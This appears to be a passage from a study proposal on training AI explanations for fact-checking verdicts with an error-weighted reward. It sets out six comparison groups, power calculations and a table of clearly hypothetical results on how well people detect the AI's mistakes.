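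A full test needs fixed advice, known answers and mistakes the AI made by itself. Fact-checking would suit it well because people can look things up. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites evidence that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim than on explanations, so any explanation would be unlikely to help on a task they can't check. The AI's confidence should also be lower on its mistakes. If nothing separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, we would learn little about weighting from a failure.

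The researchers first need a simulator fitted to the decisions of people who see both a verdict and an explanation. If the AI is right on 90% of sentences and these people see wrong verdicts at the natural rate, 5,000 of every 50,000 decisions would involve wrong advice. The researchers should test the simulator separately on those cases, and collect fresh decisions after a first round of training to correct its overestimates of people's accuracy. They would then compare six groups of new participants.

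| Group | What participants see | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The sentence alone | Shows which mistakes people would make anyway |
| Advice only | The AI's verdict | Shows whether explanations add anything |
| Evidence only | Quotations and search results | Tests a simpler alternative |
| Plain | Verdict and explanations trained with the plain accuracy reward | Main comparison |
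| Plain with warning | The same, with a warning to be suspicious | Separates suspicion from better judgment |
| Weighted | Verdict and explanations trained with an error-weighted reward | The method under test |

The rewards for the plain and weighted explanations should differ only in their weights. Both should use *q* itself rather than its logarithm, which could add another weighting, and the weights must be applied after GRPO's rescaling. The researchers should base the weights on the harm each kind of error does, for example by treating a missed mistake as four times as bad as rejecting a correct verdict. In a pilot study, they should adjust the warning until the group that sees it accepts correct advice about as often as the group that sees the weighted explanations.

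The main measures would be the acceptance rate, the detection rate and sensitivity (*d*′), reported alongside team accuracy.

To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 40% to 50%, the study would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice per group. Doubling that would be safer, since one person's decisions are not independent. If each participant judged 30 sentences, three of them with wrong verdicts, the doubled figure would require about 260 people per group, or 1,560 in total.

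The table shows three hypothetical results. Harm is the total points per 1,000 decisions, with 4 points for each AI mistake a person misses and 1 point for each correct AI verdict they reject.

| Result | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Sensitivity | Team accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | 95% | 40% | 1.4 | 89.5% | 285 |
| Weighted explanations, more suspicion | 88% | 59% | 1.4 | 85.1% | 272 |
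| Weighted explanations, better judgment | 93% | 60% | 1.7 | 89.7% | 223 |

The second row would count against error weighting, even though detection rises by 19 points and harm falls slightly. Sensitivity is unchanged, so people have only become more suspicious. If the group with the warning did just as well, one sentence on the screen would have had the same effect without any training. Error weighting would also be unnecessary if the plain explanations reached the figures in the third row.
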